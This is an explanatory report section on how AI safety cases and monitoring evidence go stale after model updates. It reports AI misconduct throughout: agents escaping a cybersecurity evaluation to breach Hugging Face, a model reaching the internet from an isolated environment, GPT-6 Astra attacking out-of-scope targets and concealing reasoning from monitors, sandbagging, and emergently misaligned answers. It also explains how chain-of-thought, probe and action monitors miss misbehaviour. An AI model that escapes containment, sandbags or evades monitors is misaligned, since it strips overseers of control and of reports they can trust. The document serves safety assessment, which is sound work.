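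This score measures how much the top claim depends on one shared factor. The labels come from company records, but the confidence levels come from expert judgement. Hobbs and colleagues treat those levels as starting points and compare ratios because they don't trust the absolute values. That probably works for a factor as widespread as Jane Green, who would rank high under almost any starting levels, but two factors that each affected a few reports could easily swap ranks if the levels changed. They also acknowledge that the time check is easy to get around, because a reviewer could leave a report unread for two days and then approve it.

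### A score for ordering doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, rank specific doubts about a safety case, which they call defeaters. They deal first with doubts about the logic of the argument, and then with doubts that would force wide changes to the system or the case. They order the rest with a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

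Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer could dismiss the doubt. Effort is a rating between 0 and 1 for the work needed to settle the doubt, and the three weights (w) reflect the team's priorities.

One example is a claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One reason to doubt this is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues give this doubt a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. With all the weights at 1, its score is (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The other doubt, that executives under commercial pressure might not shut the model down, has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so it scores 0.85. The developer should investigate the doubt about detection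 first because it scores higher.

All of these inputs are hypothetical or subjective, and the impact hardly affects the scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and recommend testing different weights. They suggest that a team short of resources might care more about effort, but changing w₃ can't affect the order because it divides every score by the same number. No positive weights could reverse the order of this pair, since the first doubt is likelier, matters more and takes less work. Swapping the two effort ratings would reverse it, changing the scores to 1.04 and 1.13 and putting the shutdown doubt first.

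To make the probabilities less subjective, Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to play experts in different fields. The copies gave estimates over up to five rounds, with a summary of the previous answers each time. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The panel also estimated probabilities for eight doubts in a published safety case template, and seven of them fell between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs usually differed by only 4 to 7 points, but that consistency doesn't show that the estimates about safety cases are right. The two closest matches to the doubts in the worked example got 69% and 67%, which are so close that their order depends almost entirely on someone's guess about effort.

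The impact figure is calculated by multiplying confidence levels as if the claims were independent. Every extra claim lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case can look weaker. The seven-day claim rests on seven such levels, and each would have to be 99.3% for the total to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can achieve this. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still gave no confidence figures for its own example safety case, which it described as too immature for them. It also cites a review of Google DeepMind's inability argument. The review found that the test results only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

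The score also doesn't reflect what an update has changed. After retraining its agent, the company would have to estimate the probabilities again, because retraining gives it more reason to doubt that its planted attacks resemble real ones but doesn't affect a doubt about the staff rota. The company can use the score to roughly sort a long list of doubts, but it should treat doubts with similar scores as tied and start with whichever it can settle soonest.

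## Capability and behaviour evidence after an update

The coding-agent company ranked its capability evaluation first because retraining could raise that estimate more than any other. The old result supported an inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm. Such an argument avoids the harder question of what the model is inclined to do, which would hardly matter if the agent couldn't break into the company's network even when testers told it to.

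Some developers have written this reasoning into policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model is below all of the framework's capability levels, because it should then lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

Updates directly threaten inability arguments because most are meant to make the model more capable. Unlike a leak in the sandbox, better programming is something the company is deliberately working towards, and much of the skill needed to break into a network is programming skill.

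### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The DeepMind safety case that outside reviewers examined comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It relies on the claim that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. The researchers used 16 tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

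If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so the safety case could in principle survive an update that gave the model the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises against relying on this. A model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and one without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The paper recommends that DeepMind show that both capabilities are missing. An update that created either one would then defeat the case.

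The 16 tests also provide less evidence than a reader might expect from their number. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, and the reviewers count only about three distinct abilities in the whole set. They consider two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model must hide traces of its actions, and in the other it must get prohibited content past a monitor. Two more count weakly against DeepMind's claim, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

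DeepMind compared the model's stealth with that of human participants, but acknowledged that there were few participants and that their results were noisy. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the comparison is unfavourable to DeepMind on two of the five stealth tests.

DeepMind later ran the tests on a successor, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, although the report refers elsewhere to five stealth tests. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached its level of concern. Because many of the tests are near-duplicates, solving three situational awareness tests could reflect one ability or three.

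Less detail is public about the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, DeepMind reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine-learning research and misalignment but judged the new model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. The gains suggest that the inability argument is getting weaker, but outsiders can't estimate how quickly without scores.

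### What the case left undefined

Because DeepMind hadn't defined the system its case covered, the reviewers modelled it themselves as 11 components, including memory, tools, permissions, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

The other components can supply capabilities that the language model lacks. A memory that persists between sessions could let an agent learn about its surroundings gradually, but most of DeepMind's situational awareness tests lasted a single session. Software that breaks work into many small actions could make each step of a harmful sequence look innocent. An update to either component could therefore invalidate the inability argument without changing the model's weights.

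Wider permissions could undermine the claim that severe harm requires stealth, because some kinds of severe harm don't. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents in which an ordinary change passed ordinary controls. A developer that lets its model release software directly should therefore re-examine the claim.

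DeepMind expected its case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers call this limit informal because DeepMind didn't tie it to a measurable criterion. Gemini 3 Pro's report came out six months after the paper, so the case would not have covered that model.

### Capability growth before the case expires

The August 2026 study of understanding in safety decisions works through a similar problem at RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots for shared workspaces. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. Its top claim covers the agent and any updates to it for three months. Over that time, the chance of unacceptable harm must be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above $10 million.

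A test on the first day provides little evidence about a version that arrives a month later. RobotCorp therefore ties its claim about code oversight to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until RobotCorp has rerun the evaluation. With a new model every six to ten weeks, this would happen once or twice in the three months.

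This rule is easier to defend than a forecast of how fast the agent will improve, because RobotCorp doesn't have to assume that nothing important changes. The drawback is that work slows while RobotCorp retests. Nobody has tried the rule in practice, and RobotCorp's evidence for its controls is still "to be gathered".

RobotCorp started with DeepMind's inability argument, but the researchers expect to remove it from the next version of the case. DeepMind had assumed its own oversight of the model, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. DeepMind's case also concerned severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, so it offers little reassurance about a loss of $10 million. The researchers think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked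 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### Estimating an expiry date

A developer that still relies on an inability argument can estimate how long it will last from the rate at which models improve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. If h is the current horizon, H the horizon at which the developer becomes concerned and d the time in which horizons double, the time left is:

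t = d × log₂(H / h)

Suppose a model manages four-hour tasks and the concern begins at 16 hours, which is two doublings away. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which leaves 178 days. A doubling time of four months, closer to the figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), leaves eight months. If the developer measured the horizon on 1 March, the argument would expire on 26 August at the faster rate and 1 November at the slower one.

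The date applies to the developer's future models, since an existing model doesn't become more capable just because time passes. Better tools or prompts can still bring an existing model closer to the limit, and the developer would then have to measure h again.

An error in the starting horizon also changes the expiry date. If the true horizon was six hours instead of four, only 126 days remain at the faster rate, and the argument expires on 5 July. The choice of H matters just as much. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of its four-hour tasks but may already complete some 16-hour tasks, so a developer that can't tolerate occasional successes should set H lower. Setting it at eight hours would leave one doubling and move the expiry date to 29 May.

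DeepMind's four-month limit can be checked in the same way. At an 89-day doubling time, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in four months, so the limit would have been sound only if Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least that far below the level of concern. DeepMind's tests can't show whether it was, because they counted solved challenges and didn't measure task lengths. The calculation is no easier for the framework's newer level for stealth and situational awareness. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that level's definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level.

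Tests of stealth also have what the reviewers describe as a finite shelf life, because a model that became stealthy enough would evade them. Its scores might stay low after the safety argument that relies on them had expired, so a developer shouldn't treat another low score as a reason to extend the argument's expiry date.

### Why one release can jump past the date

The formula assumes steady growth, but a developer's models improve in jumps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same company, completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts.

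An average of 16 steps doesn't show how close a model is to finishing. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would already finish about one attempt in five. If every attempt stopped at the same obstacle after step 16, the model would not finish until it learned to get past that obstacle, and it might then complete most of the remaining steps in a single release. The coding-agent company should therefore record where each attempt on its replica network stops and what stopped it. If every attempt stops at the same obstacle, the company should test the skill needed to get past it separately in every new version.

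Ten attempts are also too few to show that the agent can't succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even if all ten had failed, the true rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The company would need about 300 failures in a row to show that its agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, and the result would apply only to the replica network.

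Rerunning the old test may not be enough if the new model scores close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of DeepMind's cybersecurity benchmark, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. It solved none of the 13 challenges in the harder second version from start to finish. Only the second version can still support an argument that the model lacks the capability, because results from the first can now only be evidence that it has it.

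If an earlier model could do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably can too, but an earlier model's failure becomes less reassuring with every gain in capability. When DeepMind assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone build a weapon, it considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial that had included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial can reveal a risk to investigate, but if the older model gave people little help, that is weak evidence that the newer one would also give little help.

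DeepMind had better grounds for carrying results over between two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations on a similar earlier version. General capability tests then showed no material change in the final version, and a limited set of extra tests gave DeepMind no reason to repeat the full assessment.

### Behaviour can change while capability stays the same

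Evidence about behaviour matters more when developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Under DeepMind's 2026 framework, a model that reaches the new level for machine-learning research and misalignment can still be acceptable if it is secure enough against theft and DeepMind judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to significant harm. This argument depends on how the model tends to behave, which an update can change without affecting any capability score.

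DeepMind's rule for reassessing later versions might not trigger a reassessment of a version that is as capable as its predecessor but less honest. The rule calls for another capability assessment when a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and that gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Developers therefore need a separate rule for behaviour tests, and the simplest is to run them on every version whose weights have changed.

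The coding-agent company's fault tree leaves out behaviour because its figure of 1.38 in 10,000 is the risk per attempt. With 100 attempts a year, the yearly risk is about 1.4%. If retraining made the agent four times as likely to try, the yearly risk would roughly quadruple even if nothing in the tree had changed. The company can do without behaviour evidence only while its risk limit is set per attempt rather than per year.

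In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared two OpenAI models in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the results describe the model rather than the product customers use.

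The figures count completed attacks, which require both the inclination to attack and the skill to succeed. If a model tried in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts, it would score 6%. A model that tried equally often but almost always succeeded would score nearly 30%. The whole difference in the figures could therefore come from skill, or it could come from a greater willingness to ignore instructions, which would call for different repairs. A developer making this comparison should count attempts and completions separately. The regressions in honesty and in asking permission that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra are clearer examples of worsening behaviour.

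*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a comparison designed to isolate models' inclination to scheme. Gemini 3.0 Flash, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.1 Pro Preview faced the same situations with different prompts. Some prompts gave the model a hidden goal, and others encouraged it to act more independently. In one test, the model reviewed code changes that included an upgrade to a monitor for scheming, so it had a chance to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. Varying the prompt shows how much pressure it takes to produce bad behaviour, and one version might need much less than another even if both behave well under ordinary instructions.

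Rare behaviour is hard to measure. If the company's new agent stays within its permissions in 300 test runs, the company can be 95% confident that it oversteps in fewer than 1% of similar runs. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week could still overstep up to 100 times a week. To detect rarer violations, the company would need far more runs, or tests that deliberately create the conditions in which the agent is most likely to overstep.

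A change in behaviour can also undermine capability evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that a model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate what it can do. If an update makes a model less honest, the developer has more reason to doubt a low capability score, even one from a test rerun after the update.

### Safety regressions after fine-tuning

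Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Because it is cheap and often narrow, a developer may be tempted to retest only the skill it was meant to improve.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

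Another model, trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, did not become broadly misaligned. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer therefore can't predict how a dataset will affect behaviour just by checking which skill it teaches.

The 20% figure shows that a small, specialised update can invalidate behaviour results on subjects far from its own. It does not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, because the researchers selected the questions and designed the dataset to contain bad behaviour.

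Fine-tuning can also reverse the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). This gives developers a repair that needs little data, but it also shows that a behaviour result can quickly go out of date in either direction. A developer that makes a last adjustment to a model after running its behaviour tests should run them again on the version it intends to release.

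The table sets out how much a developer should redo after each kind of update.

| Kind of update | Capability evidence to redo | Behaviour evidence to redo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | All of it, with harder tests where the old model was close to the maximum score | All of it | Any skill or habit may have changed, and one release can cross a threshold |
| Further reinforcement learning | Tests of the rewarded skills and of dangerous skills that draw on them, with a short check of the rest | All of it | Rewards can change habits that capability scores don't measure |
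| Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset | Tests of the skill that the data teaches, with a short check of the rest | All of it, including subjects unrelated to the data | Narrow training can have broad effects on behaviour |
| New tools or memory | Tests in which the addition could help, run with it switched on | Tests of scope and permission, over several sessions if memory persists | The addition may supply a capability that the model lacks |
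| Changed instructions | A short check, or a full rerun if the instructions help the model plan or use tools | Tests of every behaviour that the instructions are meant to control | The weights are the same, but the model may respond differently |
| Changed safeguards outside the model | None, if testers had switched the safeguards off | None for the model alone, but rerun any test that included the old safeguards | The model is the same, but the whole system may not be |
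| Wider permitted use | Tests of any harm that the new users or tasks make possible | Tests with the new kinds of user and task | The same model meets situations that nobody has tested |

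## Monitoring evidence after an update

The coding-agent company's miss rates, 10% for the chain-of-thought monitor and 20% for the action monitor, each apply to one monitor watching one model. If the agent or the monitor changes, the company has to measure the miss rate again or justify reusing the old one.

A model can change while its product name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while Codex, its coding agent, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two by month of release. A miss rate recorded that August for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could apply to either version.

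The choice of monitor model matters too. OpenAI described its internal monitoring system in a post on 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from the monitoring prompt, which its staff had optimised for Sol. A company that moves its monitor to a better model but keeps the old prompt may therefore gain less than it expects.

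### Readers of the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor works only if the model writes down its reasoning, and that reasoning is legible and reflects what drove the model's decision. An update can break any of these conditions while making the model better at its tasks.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of an update that reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what its reasoning contained. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its findings so far come largely from tests that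 included such instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. Sol was given only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or the full record. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor from the reasoning alone, and usually from the full record, but easier to monitor from its actions alone.

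Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out evidence the monitor needed, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, but not in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. In those two, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a plausible rationale in its reasoning without mentioning the change.

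These results mean a monitor's miss rate also depends on how much the model reasons. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. If the coding-agent company turned down its agent's reasoning effort to save money, it could raise the chain-of-thought monitor's miss rate without changing the weights, prompt or tools. The company should record the effort setting alongside the miss rate.

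The company couldn't put OpenAI's scores directly into a fault tree. The measure, g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two, 0.72 could mean a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80%, or one that catches 80% and clears 90%, which has twice the miss rate. Sol also monitored its own style of reasoning in one half of the comparison and another model's in the other, so a different monitor might have found a different gap.

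The drop in monitorability also makes a more encouraging result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models behaved equally badly. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, but the flag count alone can't establish it.

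The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the abilities behind the drop. It measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol on mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing any reasoning. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, and Sol in 48%. Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, but it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. The institute had little time, could not complete tests on tasks with tools, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

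A change of architecture may explain part of this. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before producing the next word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

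#### When written reasoning is necessary

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring can fail even when a model can't do a task without written reasoning. According to the paper, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes reliable in such cases, which would have let the company worry less about hard tasks such as planning a breach.

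They gave models difficult problems, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's record, with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. If the model gives the right answer at rate p₁ with the detail and p₀ without it, then at least this share of its right answers depended on the detail:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the rates are 50% and 40%, the detail influenced at least 20% of the right answers. If the written reasoning mentions that influence in only 2% of them, a monitor reading the reasoning will miss most cases. Bürger and colleagues counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it.

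On one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such answers and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either. One explanation is that a model may need to write down one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but can take the patient's sex into account without writing that down.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour itself, not just the task around it, requires a long enough stretch of reasoning. Which behaviours meet that condition depends on the model. The old agent might have had to write out a plan that the new one can form without writing. Then the miss rate measured on the old agent would be too low for the new one. The experiments don't show how common this is. They covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, used harmless tasks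 as stand-ins for misbehaviour, and measured patterns across many answers instead of judging single transcripts.

#### Indicators to compare between versions

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) treat this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions. They chose one indicator per condition from 21 candidates. The last column of the table adds examples of updates that could break each condition.

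| Condition | Indicator | Updates that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes down its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Outside experts' access to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture | A new architecture, or pretraining that lets the model do more without writing |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score on a standard rubric | Reinforcement learning that favours short reasoning |
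| The reasoning matches the computation behind the answer | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests | Training that penalises what the reasoning reveals |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system | Any change to the model or the monitor |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | The gap between a monitor that sees the reasoning and one that sees only actions | Shorter reasoning, or a better action monitor |

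If several indicators worsen after an update, the earliest condition that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed. For example, replacing the monitor won't help much if the new model has stopped writing down the relevant reasoning.

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some, but not all, of the five indicators. The developers mostly used private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results or compare companies. Google DeepMind reported a problem similar to Astra's, calling its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative.

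OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as expecting that similar drops in future generations would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misalignment.

### Classifiers of internal activations

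An activation classifier, often called a probe, doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe turns them into a score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights that engineers fit using labelled examples of harmful and harmless activity. The probe raises a flag when s passes a threshold.

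The probe's weights are valid only if a pattern of numbers in the model's layer means the same thing as it did when the probe was fitted. This no longer holds after new pretraining, because the 300th number in one model's layer has no particular relation to the 300th in another's. If the new layers are a different size, the old probe can't produce a score. Fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights, so more of the old pattern may survive, but the developer has to measure how much.

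Suppose a probe's scores average 4 for harmful activity and 0 for harmless activity, and its threshold is 2. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates the two by an angle θ, and the probe's code and weights stay the same, the average harmful score becomes 4 × cos θ. At 30 degrees, the average is still about 3.5. At 60 degrees, it falls to the threshold of 2, so the probe misses about half of the harmful cases if their scores spread evenly around the average.

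The design of a probe also affects which updates matter. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes two systems that check activations first and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's uses every layer and covers both the user's request and the model's answer. Google DeepMind's uses one middle layer and covers only the request. A change in how the model answers is more likely to disturb Anthropic's system, while a change that moves useful information out of the middle layer is more likely to disturb Google DeepMind's. Both systems look for misuse by people, so the coding-agent company would learn little from their results about an agent that misbehaves on its own.

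The final test of a refitted probe needs transcripts that the new model produced. Engineers can refit the probe by feeding the old labelled transcripts to the new model and collecting new activations. But these activations are recorded while the new model processes another model's misbehaviour, and they might differ from its activations when it misbehaves itself.

OpenAI's probes examine every word fragment that its models generate, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next stage of review. A developer can use such a sample to estimate the miss rate, the share of genuine cases that its probes miss in service. For example, if the probes lead reviewers to 40 genuine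 cases and the 5% sample turns up two more, that suggests the probes missed about 40 cases in total, a miss rate of about 50%. With only two cases in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 78%, and the estimate leaves out anything the reviewers fail to recognise. Still, a sudden rise in the estimate after an update would be a good reason to test the probes.

### Reviewers of actions

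Action monitors depend least on how a model reasons. Using them assumes that harm is visible in the model's commands and outputs, that the monitor can interpret these, and that it receives enough of them together to detect the harm. The second assumption may fail if a more skilled agent writes code that an older monitor can't interpret.

Astra's better score than Sol's on action-only monitoring shows why a developer should examine individual cases before relying on an improvement. In two tests, the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a violation, although OpenAI judged its intent to conceal no lower. In other tests, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and in one of these it came mainly from two cases the monitor missed.

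The third assumption fails for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole trajectories, meaning all the steps in a task in sequence. It concluded that "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices" for models that may run for days or weeks.

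The company's action monitor has the same limitation if it judges commands one at a time. If retraining lets the agent work alone for two days instead of 20 minutes, the company needs planted cases in which the harm becomes clear only from the whole task. Otherwise, it would accurately measure the miss rate for a kind of misbehaviour that is no longer its main concern.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

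In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claimed that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident. OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded behaviour through it.

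In a replay of the incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

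The replay is decent evidence that the new system would catch the old behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a new model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same position, a model like Astra might have written down less of its reasoning or taken a different route, and a recording of the original incident can't show whether it would have.

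OpenAI also expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the replay tests the system on a case its engineers already knew about. The replay covers only one incident and doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary work, so a monitor that flagged everything would have passed.

The 30-hour lead also depends on the old agents' speed. If a new model completed the same attack ten times faster, the breach would come about three hours after the escape. An alert after 30 minutes would still leave two and a half hours to respond, but it would help only if somebody acted on it.

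A replay is more useful for checking a new monitor than a new model. If an updated monitor misses an incident that the previous one caught, the developer knows something has gone wrong. To learn about a new model, the developer would have to run it many times in a sealed copy of the original environment and count how often the monitors catch it.

A real incident in September provides some evidence of that kind. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The model was acting on its own this time, but one detection can't establish a miss rate, because OpenAI wouldn't know about an escape its monitors missed.

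Outside reviews of monitoring go out of date as well. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion, and published a summary on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A week later, METR corrected its summary because one fix was still under way. The review is therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI's monitoring worked by the time the summary was published.

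### What to remeasure first

The company should first measure each monitor's miss rate on transcripts from the new agent, at the same false-alarm rate as before. Testers can instruct the new agent to misbehave in a sealed environment, then mix those transcripts with transcripts of its ordinary work.

Comparing the monitor's miss rates before and after an update can mislead unless the false-alarm rate is held fixed. Suppose the action monitor scores each task from 0 to 100 for suspicion and flags anything above 70. With the old agent, it flagged 1% of harmless tasks and missed 20% of attacks. The new agent's code looks more unusual, so the same threshold now flags 3% of harmless tasks and misses only 15% of attacks. With 5,000 harmless tasks a week, staff would get 150 false alarms instead of 50. Raising the threshold to 80 might bring false alarms back to 50 but increase the miss rate to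 30%. Unless the company is willing to hire more reviewers, that 30% is the figure to compare with the old 20%.

Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that reaches a monitor. The company can often check it from logs in an afternoon. If coverage is c, the miss rate on monitored activity is m, and attacks are equally likely in both parts, the overall miss rate is:

1 − c × (1 − m)

If a monitor covers 90% of attacks and misses 20% of those, the company would miss 28% of all attacks. An update can reduce coverage by adding a tool whose activity the monitor doesn't receive, or by changing what a provider supplies. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the interface available to users, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that depended on those summaries and missed 10% of the attacks it could read about would miss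 82% overall in the worst case.

Monitoring coverage can also depend on how capable the developer judges the new model to be. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only most workloads for models between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra in capability. If OpenAI underestimated a new model's capability, it could monitor too few of that model's workloads.

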